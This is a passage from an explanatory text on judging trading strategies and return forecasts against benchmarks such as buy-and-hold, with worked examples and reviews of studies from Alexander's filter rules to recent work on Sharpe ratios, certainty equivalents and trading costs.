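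The premise about skill follows from the split of a rule's average excess return into exposure and timing. To derive that split, write w for exposure and r for the market's excess return, as before, with w̄ and r̄ for their averages over the test. In any period, w = w̄ + (w − w̄) and r = r̄ + (r − r̄). Multiplying these two expressions gives four terms. Two of them disappear on averaging, because deviations from an average themselves average zero. What remains is

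average of (w × r) = w̄ × r̄ + average of (w − w̄)(r − r̄)

The last term is the covariance, which measures timing. An investor could have earned the other part, w̄ × r̄, by keeping a constant fraction w̄ of their wealth in the market. Subtracting the market's own average return from both sides gives

rule − buy-and-hold = timing − (1 − w̄) × r̄

To beat buy-and-hold, a rule's timing must therefore earn more than the rule gives up by being out of the market. A rule that holds either the index or cash earns the same as buy-and-hold on the days when it is in the market, so before costs it beats buy-and-hold only if the market does worse than cash, on average, on the days when it is out.

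If investors always require a higher expected return on stocks than on cash, no rule that switches between the two can have a higher expected return than buy-and-hold, whatever information it uses. This is true even if the rule can tell good periods for stocks from less good ones, because the expected return on stocks is still above that on cash in the less good periods.

### A ten-year example

Suppose the market earns 8% a year more than cash over ten years, with a volatility of 16%. A learned rule that switches between the market and cash is in the market 75% of the time and earns 6.4% a year more than cash before costs.

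The rule's timing added only 0.4 percentage points a year over holding the market on a random 75% of days, which would earn 0.75 × 8%, or 6.0%, on average. The rule looks good compared with zero mostly because it held the market on those days.

Those 0.4 points could easily be luck. If a rule is in the market 75% of the time and otherwise out, its exposure has a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25), or 0.43. If exposure and return are unrelated, the timing term has a standard deviation of about 0.43 × 16%, or 6.9% a year. The standard error of its ten-year average is 6.9/√10, or 2.2 points. A rule with no timing ability would do at least this well about 43% of the time.

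| Strategy | Return over cash | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 8.0% | 16.0% | 0.50 |
| The learned rule | 6.4% | 13.9% | 0.46 |
| Random timing, in the market 75% of days | 6.0% | 13.9% | 0.43 |
| A constant 75% in the market | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.50 |

The rule trails buy-and-hold by 1.6 points a year, because timing added 0.4 points but being out of the market gave up 25% of 8%, or 2.0 points. Its Sharpe ratio is also lower. Random timing earns the same on average as a constant 75% holding, but moving all the money in and out adds risk. Timing therefore has to add some return just to match the Sharpe ratio of a fixed mix, here about 0.9 points a year.

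Ten years of returns can't show that the rule is worse than buy-and-hold either, because the shortfall of 1.6 points has a standard error of about 2.5. Buy-and-hold is the right benchmark, but using it doesn't reduce the noise. If the timing really is worth 0.4 points a year, an investor would need more than 1,100 years of returns for that gain to be two standard errors above zero.

### Base rates in forecast accuracy

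Forecast accuracy can mislead in the same way. If the market rises on 53% of days, a program that always predicts a rise is right 53% of the time. A program that predicts a rise on a random 75% of days, and a fall on the rest, is right 51.5% of the time on average (0.75 × 53% + 0.25 × 47%). If a learned model with the same mix of predictions is right 52.5% of the time, it is more accurate than a coin toss or the random program, but less accurate than always predicting a rise.

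The base rate also depends on the length of the forecast period. If returns in the ten-year example follow a normal distribution, the market beats cash on 51% of days, 56% of months and 69% of years. A model that predicts 56% of months correctly may therefore have no skill, although the same accuracy on daily returns would be remarkable. Small improvements over the base rate are also hard to establish. An accuracy of 54% is two standard errors above a known base rate of 53% only after about 10,000 trading days, or 40 years.

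A model can even forecast the chance of a rise correctly without forecasting returns. Suppose the expected excess return is 0.03% every day but volatility varies. The market has about a 52.4% chance of beating cash on a calm day with a volatility of 0.5%, and about a 50.6% chance on a turbulent day with a volatility of 2%. A rise is the more likely outcome on both days, so the best prediction of direction doesn't change. Brou and Luger (2026), in *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns*, use the link between volatility and direction to forecast monthly US stock returns. They forecast the sign and the size of the return separately and then combine the two. They leave the average return in the data because subtracting it first can hide this link. Their basic benchmark is the historical average forecast, which already includes the market's usual gain.

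Accuracy also doesn't reflect the size of market moves. A rule can be right on most days and still earn less than the index by missing a few large gains.

### Filter rules from 1961 to the 1990s

Early tests of technical rules show how much the benchmark can change how good a result looks. In 1961, Sidney Alexander published tests of filter rules on US stock indices. A 5% filter buys when the price has risen 5% from its most recent low, and sells when it has fallen 5% from its most recent high. Whelan (2006) gives Alexander's annual returns, before trading costs, alongside those of buy-and-hold.

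| Period | 5% filter | Buy-and-hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1897–1914 | 20.5% | 3.2% |
| 1914–1929 | 15.8% | 14.1% |
| 1929–1959 | 36.8% | 3.0% |

Next to zero, a return of 15.8% a year looks excellent. Next to buy-and-hold, the rule's advantage in 1914–1929 was only 1.7 points.

The advantages in the other two periods were enormous, but they came largely from a mistake. Alexander had assumed that an investor could always trade at exactly 5% above the low or 5% below the high, even when the price jumped past that level. In 1964 he repeated the tests without this assumption and called the remaining profits "rather puny". A comparison with buy-and-hold can't reveal this kind of error, because it raises the rule's return without changing the benchmark's.

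Eugene Fama and Marshall Blume's *Filter Rules and Stock-Market Trading* (1966) corrected a second problem, Alexander's omission of dividends. Holders of a stock receive its dividends and short sellers have to pay them, so leaving them out favours a rule that is often short or out of the market. Fama and Blume included dividends and tested 24 filters, from 0.5% to 50%, on the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones Industrial Average in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Averaged over the filters, the rules did worse than buy-and-hold for 28 of the 30 stocks even before commissions, and after commissions they made a profit on only four.

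The smallest filters were the exception. The long positions of the 0.5% filter earned 20.9% a year before costs, compared with about 9.9% for buy-and-hold. But this filter traded so often that a clearing fee of 0.1% per round trip, which even members of the exchange had to pay, cut its return to 12.5%. Fama and Blume argued that an investor's other costs would eliminate the rest of the advantage.

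Whelan found a similar pattern decades later in 181 European stocks between 1990 and 2000. Before trading costs, a 1% filter beat buy-and-hold for 116 of them and a 10% filter for only 30. Prices apparently have a slight tendency to keep moving in the same direction, but only over periods so short that an investor must trade constantly to use it.

In 1967, Robert Levy reported large profits from buying stocks whose prices were far above their average over the past 27 weeks. According to Jegadeesh and Titman (1993), Michael Jensen and George Benington pointed out in 1970 that Levy had examined 68 rules before choosing this one. Jensen and Benington tested the rule over a long period, mostly outside Levy's sample, and found that it did no better than buy-and-hold.

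### Trading rules evolved by a genetic algorithm

All these researchers wrote their rules by hand. Allen and Karjalainen had a program learn them instead, using a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. Their study is a good early test of machine learning against buy-and-hold, because the program tried to beat that benchmark from the start. One run worked as follows:

1. The program creates 500 random rules. The building blocks are past prices, their averages, highs and lows over some number of days, arithmetic, and logical terms such as "and", "or" and "if".
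2. It scores each rule by its return over five training years, after costs, minus the return of buy-and-hold.
3. It picks two rules, favouring those with high scores, and replaces a random part of one with a part of the other. The new rule takes the place of an old one, usually a poor one. After 500 replacements, a generation is complete.
4. It tests the best rule of each generation on the next two years, called the selection period, and saves the rule if it beats the best one saved so far.
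5. It stops after 50 generations, or after 25 without improvement, and the researchers test the saved rule on all later years up to 1995.

Each rule held either the index or Treasury bills. Allen and Karjalainen made ten runs from each of ten starting years, spaced five years apart from 1929 to 1974. Each test period began seven years after the starting year, so the first began in 1936 and the last in 1981. They repeated the experiment with three levels of trading costs. Some runs saved no rule because none had beaten buy-and-hold in the selection period.

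| Cost of each purchase or sale | Rules saved | Rules that beat buy-and-hold in the test | Average annual return minus buy-and-hold | Trades a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98 | 41 | −1.0% | 18 |
| 0.25% | 89 | 17 | −2.1% | 3.8 |
| 0.5% | 73 | 7 | −2.4% | 1.4 |

At a cost of 0.25%, which Allen and Karjalainen consider the most reasonable, the rules were in the market on 57% of days and trailed buy-and-hold by about 2% a year. The tests all end in 1995 and have many years in common, so the 89 rules provide much less evidence than 89 separate experiments would.

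Many of the rules had some ability to forecast. For example, the best of the ten rules trained from 1934, chosen in hindsight, was in the market on 70% of days between 1941 and 1995. The index gained an average of 0.039% a day when the rule was in the market and 0.005% when it was out, a statistically significant difference. By the identity above, that timing was worth about 1.9% a year before costs. The rule still finished 0.3% a year behind buy-and-hold, because trading costs and missing part of the market's rise together took away more than the timing added.

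Most of this forecasting ability came from a known pattern, the index's slight tendency to move in the same direction from one day to the next. When Allen and Karjalainen traded a day after each signal instead of at the closing price that produced it, the average gap between the index's daily return on "in" days and "out" days fell from 0.07 to 0.02 percentage points for the best rules.

The comparison also overstated the rules' relative performance because the index left out dividends. If dividends averaged 4% a year, they would have added four percentage points to buy-and-hold's annual return, but only about 2.3 to that of a rule in the market 57% of the time. That would widen the average gap from about 2% to almost 4% a year, although a program trained on returns with dividends might have learned to stay in the market more.

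The rules' main attraction was lower risk. Their annual returns had a volatility of 10.0%, compared with 14.7% for the index. But an investor could have had the same volatility by keeping 68% of their money in the index and 32% in cash. That mix would have earned only 68% of the index's advantage over cash, so it would have trailed buy-and-hold by 2% a year only if the index had beaten cash by more than 6% a year. Without dividends, the index's advantage was far smaller. In *Risk-adjusted, ex ante, optimal technical trading rules in equity markets* (1999), Neely retested rules of this kind with adjustments for risk. The adjustments improved the rules' performance relative to buy-and-hold, but he found no evidence that they significantly outperformed it.

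Allen and Karjalainen had earlier reached a more favourable conclusion. In a working paper with the same title, written in 1995 and posted online in 1998, they trained rules only on data from 1963 to 1969, and the rules beat buy-and-hold after costs in a test on 1970 to 1989. *Using genetic algorithms to find technical trading rules in financial markets*, a dissertation on the same method, calls the excess returns for those years statistically significant. For the published study, they used ten training periods to guard against a lucky choice of dates. The results varied so much that a single period could have favoured either the rules or buy-and-hold. With costs of 0.1%, all ten rules trained from 1959 beat buy-and-hold, by an average of 3.6% a year, while all ten trained from 1969 trailed it, by an average of 5.1%.

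### Matching the benchmark to the strategy

Buy-and-hold is the right benchmark for a rule that trades one index because the investor could have held the index without forecasting. The same reasoning leads to a different benchmark for other strategies.

A cautious rule can earn less than the market and still do better at equal risk. Suppose the rule earns 5 percentage points a year more than cash with a volatility of 8%, while the market earns 8 points more than cash with a volatility of 16%. A portfolio split equally between the market and cash also has a volatility of 8%, but it earns only 4 points more than cash, one point less than the rule.

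Dow theory, a set of ideas about market trends from around 1900, may be a real example of this. William Peter Hamilton of the *Wall Street Journal* used it to forecast the stock market in 255 editorials between 1902 and 1929. CXO Advisory, a website that reviews investment research, describes a study by Brown, Goetzmann and Kumar that turned these editorials into trades. Hamilton predicted the market's short-term direction correctly about 60% of the time. Over some long periods, following him gave better risk-adjusted returns than buy-and-hold, but not higher returns.

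Whelan objects that a test of risk-adjusted returns concerns "an altogether different hypothesis" from whether the rule beats the market. These are separate questions, but most investors care about risk, and those who can borrow cheaply can turn a higher Sharpe ratio into a higher return. For an investor who can't borrow and wants at least the market's return, a cautious rule that earns less than the market is no use on its own.

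Comparisons at equal exposure and at equal volatility can also give different results. Equal average exposure isolates the timing term, whereas at equal volatility a rule also benefits from being in the market on calm days, as Allen and Karjalainen's rules tended to be, even if it can't forecast returns.

A strategy that borrows needs the opposite adjustment. In the ten-year example, keeping 150% of the investor's wealth in the market would earn 12% a year over cash without any skill, before the extra cost of borrowing, so beating the index's 8% is not evidence of skill. The fair benchmark is a constant 150% holding with the same borrowing costs.

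A long-short portfolio buys some stocks and sells others short in roughly equal amounts. The short sales fund the purchases, so the investor's own money can stay in cash, and the baseline is the return on cash. However, equal amounts don't guarantee zero exposure to the market. If the stocks it buys typically move 1.2% when the market moves 1%, and the stocks it sells move 0.9%, the portfolio has a market exposure of 0.3. In the example, it would earn 2.4% a year over cash without any skill at choosing stocks. To find the alpha, the researcher should subtract that 2.4% and the returns from other known risk factors, such as a preference for small companies.

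A rule that alternates between buying and shorting a single index is not a long-short portfolio in this sense. If it is long two-thirds of the time and short one-third, its average exposure is one-third, and with random timing it would earn a third of the market's excess return. Such a rule can do badly in a rising market, because it loses the market's return whenever it is short. CXO Advisory reports on 26 technical rules that had been profitable between 1897 and 1986, including one that bought the Dow when it was above its 50-day average and shorted it otherwise. The rules' profits disappeared abruptly in data from 1987 to 2011, although the Dow rose to about six times its starting level.

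Zero is a reasonable benchmark for trading currencies, since one currency's gain is another's loss and there is no general reward for holding one rather than the other. An investor who always holds the currency with the higher interest rate may earn such a reward, and would need a benchmark that includes it. But a zero benchmark does not protect against overfitting. Whelan examined 35 combinations of a currency and a filter in the futures market. Thirty of them made profits significant at the 5% level between 1976 and 1990, but only five were significant even at the 25% level between 1991 and 2000, fewer than the eight or nine expected by chance.

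The benchmark for a rule that picks stocks is the whole list it picks from. That list should be free of survivorship bias and should weight its stocks as the rule does. Otherwise, a rule that puts equal amounts into each pick may beat an index dominated by large companies only because small ones did well. *Does the Dow 10 Investment Strategy Beat the Dow Statistically and Economically* compares all 30 stocks in the Dow with a popular rule that buys the ten with the highest dividend yields. Between 1946 and 1995, the ten had significantly higher average returns than the 30. They were also riskier, cost more to trade and led to higher taxes, and the advantage disappeared after adjusting for these differences.

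A strategy that trades several kinds of asset should be compared with a fixed mix of the same assets. Devanathan, Tzikas and Boyd (2026), in *Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios*, simulated a forecasting strategy for stocks, bonds, gold and cash from 2006 to 2026. After trading costs, its Sharpe ratio was 1.08, compared with 0.56 for the traditional mix of 60% stocks and 40% bonds. With that comparison alone, any benefit from owning gold would look like forecasting skill, so they also used a fixed mix of 50% stocks, 30% bonds and 20% gold. To check whether controlling risk could explain the rest, they ran seven standard allocation methods on the same assets with the same volatility target, which had Sharpe ratios between 0.60 and 0.85.

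These benchmarks are careful, but the strategy's own figure is not fully out-of-sample, because Devanathan and colleagues tried several windows for estimating volatility and chose 11 days after seeing which performed well. A fixed mix also has the wrong weights if the strategy holds more stocks than the mix on average. Javier Estrada's test of "buying the dip", described by CXO Advisory, compares a 60/40 mix of stocks and bonds with a strategy that moves a quarter of the bonds into stocks after prices fall, raising the share of stocks to 70%. If the strategy holds 70% in stocks a third of the time and stocks beat bonds by 5 percentage points a year, the higher exposure alone adds about 0.17 points a year. A benchmark with the strategy's own average weights, here about 63% stocks, would remove this advantage.

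### Tests in a boom or a crash

Whether the market rises or falls during a test can, almost by itself, decide whether a strategy beats buy-and-hold. Whelan applied filter rules to more than 400 large US stocks in each year of the 1990s. Each rule held either the stock or cash that earned no interest, and he ignored trading costs. The table shows the share of stocks for which each filter beat buy-and-hold in a year when the US market fell slightly and in a year when it rose by more than a third.

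| Filter | 1990 (falling market) | 1995 (rising market) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 20% |
| 2% | 74% | 17% |
| 3% | 70% | 18% |

The filters spent part of each year in cash, which helped in 1990 and hurt in 1995. Their forecasting did not become much worse between those years. If the market loses 30% relative to cash in a year, a rule that is in the market on a random 75% of days would lose about 22.5%, beating buy-and-hold by 7.5 points without any skill. If the market gains 30%, the same rule would trail by 7.5 points.

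Comparing the rule with a constant holding at the same average exposure removes this effect and leaves only the timing term. But the timing term means little if it depends on a single event. Leaving the market just before one crash and returning afterwards counts as one good decision, however many days of returns the backtest contains, so a useful test period needs several rises and falls.

### Whether buy-and-hold benefits from hindsight

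One can object that buy-and-hold is itself a strategy chosen with hindsight. Researchers mostly study the United States, whose stock market did unusually well in the twentieth century, and investors in 1928 could not have known that it would. Investors who held Russian stocks in 1917 or Chinese stocks in 1949 lost everything, and Japan's Nikkei index did not regain its 1989 peak until 2024.

This is a good reason not to assume that buy-and-hold will always do well, but it does not make zero a better benchmark. A rule tested on US stocks benefited from the same lucky choice of market, in proportion to its exposure. Comparing the rule with a holding of the same stocks removes most of that luck from the result, whereas comparing it with zero leaves it all in.

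Hindsight can still bias the comparison against rules that spend time in cash. If the market rose more than investors had reason to expect, being out of it cost more than it will in future. An investor can correct for this by putting a lower expected market return into the identity. In the ten-year example, the rule's timing added 0.4 points a year, and being out of the market 25% of the time cost 2.0 points because the market beat cash by 8%. If the investor expects the market to beat cash by only 4% in future, and the timing persists, the rule would trail buy-and-hold by 0.6 points instead of 1.6. It would come out ahead if the market beat cash by less than 1.6%. The timing estimate does not depend on the market's average return, because it uses only deviations from that average.

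Buy-and-hold is also much harder to overfit than a learned rule because it has no settings to adjust. The investor chooses only the market and the dates, and researchers can limit those choices by naming the markets in advance and including ones that closed or collapsed. A rule that moved to cash before such a collapse would deserve credit, unless it had also moved to cash before most of the rises elsewhere.

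## When a forecast has economic value

Comparing a strategy with buy-and-hold shows how well the whole strategy performed, but not how much its forecasts were worth. Their value depends on how an investor turns them into positions, what the investor pays to trade and how much risk the investor will accept.

### The gain over doing without the forecast

A forecast's economic value is how much it improves an investor's net, risk-adjusted result over the best the investor could do without it. A claim of value is therefore incomplete without a description of the investor, including their attitude to risk, their trading costs and any limits on borrowing or short selling. In *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, Dorfman and McIntosh (1997) say that people would pay a forecaster only for the profit they could not have made without help.

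Dorfman and McIntosh also show that the same accuracy can be worth very different amounts in two markets. They took daily prices of corn and soybean futures and generated artificial forecasts that correctly predicted the next day's direction a chosen share of the time. A simulated trader bought or shorted one contract according to each forecast and paid $50 for each purchase and matching sale. The table gives the certainty equivalent of a year's trading at 1988 prices, the guaranteed amount the trader would accept instead of the risky profit.

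| Days with the right direction | Corn | Soybeans |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$6,340 | −$7,490 |
| 55% | −$1,879 | $5,157 |
| 60% | $2,313 | $17,599 |
| 100% | $36,970 | $120,342 |

Forecasts that were right on 55% of days would have been worth about $5,000 to the soybean trader and nothing to the corn trader, who would have done better not to trade. Soybean prices moved much more that year, so each correct forecast would have earned more relative to the same trading cost.

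A forecast can do better than another and still have no economic value. In *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions*, Wright (2026) adjusted a model's forecasts of stock index futures to suit the trading decision and its costs. The Sharpe ratio rose from −3.62 to −2.29 during a period of losses, but an investor who ignored both sets of forecasts and stayed in cash would have lost nothing.

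### How accuracy and profit can differ

Suppose an investor holds a stock index in any month when the forecast excess return is positive and holds cash otherwise. Here are three forecasts for the same four months.

| | Actual excess return | Constant forecast | Cautious forecast | Exaggerated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 2% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 6% |
| Month 2 | −1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | −5% |
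| Month 3 | 3% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 7% |
| Month 4 | −2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | −6% |
| Average squared error | – | 4.25 | 2.24 | 16 |
| Investor's total excess return | – | 2% | 2% | 5% |

The cautious forecast has about half the squared error of the constant one, but it earns this investor nothing extra because it is always positive and so never changes the position. The exaggerated forecast has by far the largest errors but earns the most because it always predicts the right direction.

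The ranking also depends on how the investor trades. An investor who followed the cautious forecast by holding 120%, 10%, 150% and 20% of their wealth in the index would have earned 6.4%. An investor who kept the same average exposure throughout would have earned 1.5%.

This gap between accuracy and profit may explain why companies buy professional forecasts that seem no more accurate than simple ones. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, found only very weak relationships between the usual error measures and the profits from trading on a forecast. Dorfman and McIntosh report that the forecasts were of Treasury bill interest rates, and that larger errors often correlated with larger profits. How often a forecast got the direction right did correlate significantly with profit.

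Directional accuracy is a better guide for a trader who only bets on direction, but it has the base-rate problem described earlier and ignores the size of each move. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* argues more generally that people should evaluate a forecast through the decision that depends on it. According to its abstract, meteorologists already used this idea, but standard textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned it.

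### Out-of-sample R² and the historical average

The usual accuracy measure for forecasts of the whole market is the out-of-sample R². Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, define it as

R² = 1 − (sum of (r − f)²) / (sum of (r − h)²)

Here r is the actual return, f is the model's forecast, and h is the historical average, the mean of all returns up to the time of the forecast. A positive value means the model had smaller squared errors than the historical average. In the earlier imaginary market, forecasting 0.5% every month scored about 1.3% against a forecast of zero, but it would score about zero against the historical average.

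The historical average return is a benchmark for forecasts, as buy-and-hold is for trading strategies. Someone who uses it as a forecast assumes that the expected return never changes, so they have no reason to time the market. If the average is always above zero, an investor who uses it to choose between the index and cash never sells. In Brou and Luger's study of monthly US stock returns from 1981 to 2021, every historical average forecast was positive, so the trading rule based on those forecasts was identical to buy-and-hold and turned $1 into $104.63.

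Brou and Luger compared ten forecasting methods, each with one to eight economic predictors. The best version of their own method used three predictors and turned $1 into $181.68 after a cost of 0.1% for each switch, beating buy-and-hold by about 1.5 percentage points a year. However, this was the best of several versions, and the method did less well with four to six predictors.

Their results on real data also show that an inaccurate forecast can have economic value. An ordinary linear regression had a negative R² with any number of predictors, but with three predictors it made $112.79, slightly more than buy-and-hold. With five predictors, it made only $62.31.

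Returns may be predictable even when a forecast's R² is slightly negative. Campbell and Thompson note that a regression has to estimate an extra coefficient, and the error in that estimate makes its forecasts worse than the historical average when returns are unpredictable. An R² of zero is therefore weak evidence of some predictability.

### How a small R² can raise returns

Goyal and Welch had found that the historical average almost always beat regressions on economic variables. In response, Campbell and Thompson added two simple restrictions to those regressions. They set a coefficient to zero when its estimated sign was the opposite of the one theory suggested, and they set any negative forecast of the excess return to zero. They had seen the whole history when they chose these restrictions, so the test is only pseudo-out-of-sample.

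With both restrictions, a regression on the ratio of ten-year average earnings to share prices had a monthly out-of-sample R² of 0.43%. That sounds negligible, but Campbell and Thompson show that one should compare it with the market's squared Sharpe ratio. They write the market's excess return as

r = μ + x + ε

where μ is its long-run average, x is the part an investor can predict, with an average of zero, and ε is noise. The investor chooses an exposure w to maximise expected return minus (A/2) times variance, where A measures risk aversion. The best exposure is the expected excess return divided by A times the variance.

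An investor without the forecast expects μ every month and holds a constant amount. The average excess return on their wealth is S²/A, where S is the market's Sharpe ratio per period. An investor who knows x expects μ + x and bears only the variance of ε. Averaging over all values of x, this investor earns

(S² + R²) / (A × (1 − R²))

When R² and S² are both small, where S is the Sharpe ratio, a forecast raises an investor's average excess return by a proportion close to R²/S². The monthly Sharpe ratio of US stocks since 1871 was 0.108, so S² is about 1.2%. A forecast with an R² of 0.43% therefore raises the average excess return by 0.43/1.2, or 36%. With a risk aversion of three, the increase is about 1.7 percentage points a year.

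The informed investor also takes more risk, and in this model exactly half of the extra return compensates for it. The forecast is therefore worth about 0.9 points a year. The annual Sharpe ratio rises from 0.37 to about 0.44, which is useful but sounds less impressive than 36%.

Under the same formula, a monthly R² of 10% would multiply the investor's average excess return by more than ten. Campbell and Thompson call regressions with a large R² "too profitable to believe", so such a result is a reason to check for data leakage. A larger R² is more plausible for annual returns, since the squared Sharpe ratio also grows with the length of the period.

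The relation makes the strong assumptions that the investor knows the true values of μ and x, volatility is constant, trading is free, and borrowing and shorting are unlimited. If x is normally distributed, the exposure in the worked case has a standard deviation of about 60% of its average, and the investor is short about 5% of the time. Campbell and Thompson therefore also simulated an investor who kept between 0% and 150% of their wealth in stocks and estimated volatility from the past five years. The gains were commonly worth 0.5 percentage points a year or more before trading costs.

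### Alpha

To measure alpha, a researcher fits a regression of the strategy's excess return on the market's:

strategy = α + β × market + e

If a rule switches between the index and cash, and its exposure is unrelated to the market's volatility, its β roughly equals its average exposure and its α roughly equals its timing gain. The learned rule in the ten-year example has a β of about 0.75 and an α of 0.4% a year.

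The standard error of α is approximately the annual volatility of e divided by the square root of the number of years. For the rule, that is 6.9%/√10, or 2.2 percentage points, the same as the standard error of the timing gain.

Alpha helps an investor decide whether to add a strategy to a market holding. The best combination of the two has a squared Sharpe ratio equal to the market's squared Sharpe ratio plus (α/V)², where V is the annual volatility of e. Even if the rule's α of 0.4% were real, adding the rule would raise the Sharpe ratio only from 0.50 to 0.503.

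Alpha grows with the size of the bets, so a manager who borrows to double every position also doubles the alpha. The borrowing doesn't change the ratio α/V or the t-statistic, so they are better for comparing strategies. All three measures also depend on which risk factors the researcher includes, because a return from an omitted factor counts as alpha.

### Differences between Sharpe ratios

One can also ask whether a strategy's Sharpe ratio is higher than the benchmark's. The two returns often move together, which makes the difference easier to measure than two separate ratios. If ρ is the correlation between them, the standard error of the difference in annual ratios over y years is roughly

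√(2 × (1 − ρ) / y)

In the ten-year example, the rule's Sharpe ratio is 0.46 and the market's is 0.50. Their returns have a correlation of about 0.87, so the standard error of the difference between the ratios is 0.16, four times the difference itself.

This approximation assumes independent, normally distributed returns. In *Robust performance hypothesis testing with the Sharpe ratio*, Ledoit and Wolf (2008) showed that the standard test built on those assumptions finds a difference too often when returns have extreme values or depend on earlier returns. In one of their simulations of ten years of monthly data, two strategies had equal true Sharpe ratios, but the standard test at the 5% level found a difference 14.5% of the time.

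Ledoit and Wolf recommend a block bootstrap instead, similar to the one in White's Reality Check but applied to the difference between the two ratios. This test wrongly found a difference in 5.1% of the same simulations. When they compared two mutual funds over the ten years to 2003, the standard test gave a p-value of 3.9% and the bootstrap gave 9.2%.

A strategy with a lower Sharpe ratio than the market's can still be useful. Investors can use the ratio to choose between strategies if they can hold only one. The learned rule has a lower ratio than the market but a positive alpha, so adding a little of it to a market holding would help slightly if that alpha were real and trading were free.

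### Certainty-equivalent returns

A certainty-equivalent return is the sure return that an investor would accept in exchange for a risky one. For an investor who cares about mean and variance, it is

average return − (A/2) × variance

Comparing certainty equivalents comes closest to the definition of economic value, because it gives the result in percentage points a year for a stated investor. The difference between the certainty equivalents with and without the forecast is the highest annual fee the investor should pay for it.

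The next table applies the formula to the ten-year example before costs. All returns are over cash.

| Risk aversion (A) | Buy-and-hold | The learned rule | Best constant mix of market and cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.4% | 4.5% | 6.3% (156% in the market) |
| 4 | 2.9% | 2.6% | 3.1% (78%) |
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 2.1% (52%) |

A forecast's economic value should be measured against the constant mix that suits the investor, because buy-and-hold can be too easy to beat. For the most cautious investor, the rule beats buy-and-hold by 0.3 points a year, but this doesn't show a gain from forecasting, because this investor should never have put everything into stocks. A constant 52% holding in stocks requires no forecast and beats both by a wide margin.

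Brou and Luger report that, for an investor with a risk aversion of five, their best three-predictor strategy had a certainty-equivalent gain of 1.9 percentage points a year over buy-and-hold. Based on their figures for the market's return and volatility, the same investor could have gained about 0.3 points just by keeping 78% in stocks. A poor choice of benchmark therefore explains only a small part of the measured gain, though part of it may also come from picking the best version of the strategy.

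The main weakness of this measure is that people rarely know their own risk aversion. It also treats unusually large gains as risk and gives too little weight to rare disasters. Brou and Luger therefore repeat the calculation with a power utility function, which averages (1 + return) raised to the power 1 − A and penalises very large losses much more.

### Tests of timing ability

Some tests examine the forecasts directly. One, which Henriksson and Merton proposed in 1981, adds the proportion of market rises that the forecaster predicted to the proportion of falls they predicted. The sum is 1 for a forecaster with no skill, however often the market rises. A program that always predicts a rise scores 1 + 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5. Subtracting 1 from the sum gives the Kuipers score, which weather forecasters use.

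Pesaran and Timmermann's 1992 test compares how often forecasts get the direction right with how often they would if forecasts and outcomes were unrelated. In the earlier base-rate example, the learned model was right on 52.5% of days, compared with 51.5% for unrelated forecasts with the same mix of rises and falls. Over ten years of daily data, that difference is only about 1.2 standard errors.

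The model's timing ability might have no economic value even if it were real. Its accuracy implies that the market rose on 51% of the days when the model predicted a fall. If rises and falls are equally large on average, an investor who sells on those days earns less than one who ignores the model.

Henriksson and Merton also offered a version that takes the size of each move into account, by adding a term to the alpha regression:

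strategy = α + β × market + c × max(0, −market) + e

An investor who held the index whenever it was about to beat cash, and held cash otherwise, would have β = 1 and c = 1, because the extra term cancels every loss. But an investor can also get a positive c without forecasting, by buying insurance against market falls. The price of the insurance lowers α, so a researcher has to look at α and c together.

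### Leverage and crash insurance

A manager can raise most of these measures without any skill. Suppose a fund keeps its money in cash and sells insurance against a market crash. Each month it collects a premium of 0.5% of its wealth and has a 1% chance of having to pay out 50%. On average the insurance earns nothing. But the fund has a 55% chance of going five years without a crash, in which case it will show an excess return of 6% a year with no volatility.

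Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) show in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* that a manager who can trade options but can't forecast gets the highest expected Sharpe ratio by selling protection against large falls and giving up the largest gains. This strategy produces modest profits with an occasional crash. They describe a hedge fund that boasted of the industry's highest Sharpe ratio in 1998 and apparently owed part of it to selling such protection. A Chicago museum lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

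The Sharpe ratio can also make great skill look ordinary, because it counts variation among gains as risk. Goetzmann and colleagues imagined an analyst who always knew which half of the companies in an industry would do better over the next year. From 1981 to 1999, buying that half and shorting the other would have gained about 64% a year in a typical industry and never lost money over a year. In half the industries, the Sharpe ratio would still not have been much above 3.

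| Measure | Effect of leverage | Effect of selling crash insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Grows in proportion, but its t-statistic does not | Usually raises it until a crash comes |
| Difference in Sharpe ratios | None if constant and borrowing costs no more than cash pays | Raises it, sometimes even after including crashes |
| Certainty-equivalent return | Can raise it if the benchmark may not borrow | Raises it until a crash comes; power utility then penalises the loss heavily |
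| Share of correct directions | None | None, but the measure ignores the size of losses |

Leverage that changes over time can raise even the Sharpe ratio. Goetzmann and colleagues found that a manager trying to raise the ratio should borrow more after poor results, to give later returns more weight in the record.

Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, found that such gaming could have a large effect on popular measures even when trading is expensive. They derived a measure that resists gaming and resembles an average of power utility over the return history. But a crash that has not happened yet cannot affect any measure of past performance. The insurance fund's five quiet years would look excellent by this measure too, so an investor also needs to know what the strategy holds.

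### Trading costs and capacity

The simplest check on a forecast is its break-even cost, which is the annual gain before costs divided by the number of trades a year. Suppose the learned rule in the ten-year example makes 20 one-way trades a year, each moving all of the investor's wealth into or out of the market. Its timing gain is 0.4 percentage points a year, so it breaks even at a cost of 2 basis points (0.02%) a trade. At 5 basis points a trade, costs total 1.0 points a year and the gain becomes a loss of 0.6 points.

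Part of the cost of a trade is the spread between the prices at which dealers buy and sell. If a share's quotes are $99.99 and $100.01, each purchase or sale costs about 1 basis point relative to the middle price. Large orders also move the price against the trader. A common approximation is that this price impact equals the asset's daily volatility times the square root of the order's size as a fraction of daily trading volume.

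Price impact limits a strategy's capacity, the amount of money it can manage profitably. For example, a forecast might gain 2 percentage points a year before costs, with 20 trades a year in a share with daily volatility of 1% and trading volume of $1 billion a day. The spread costs 1 basis point a trade.

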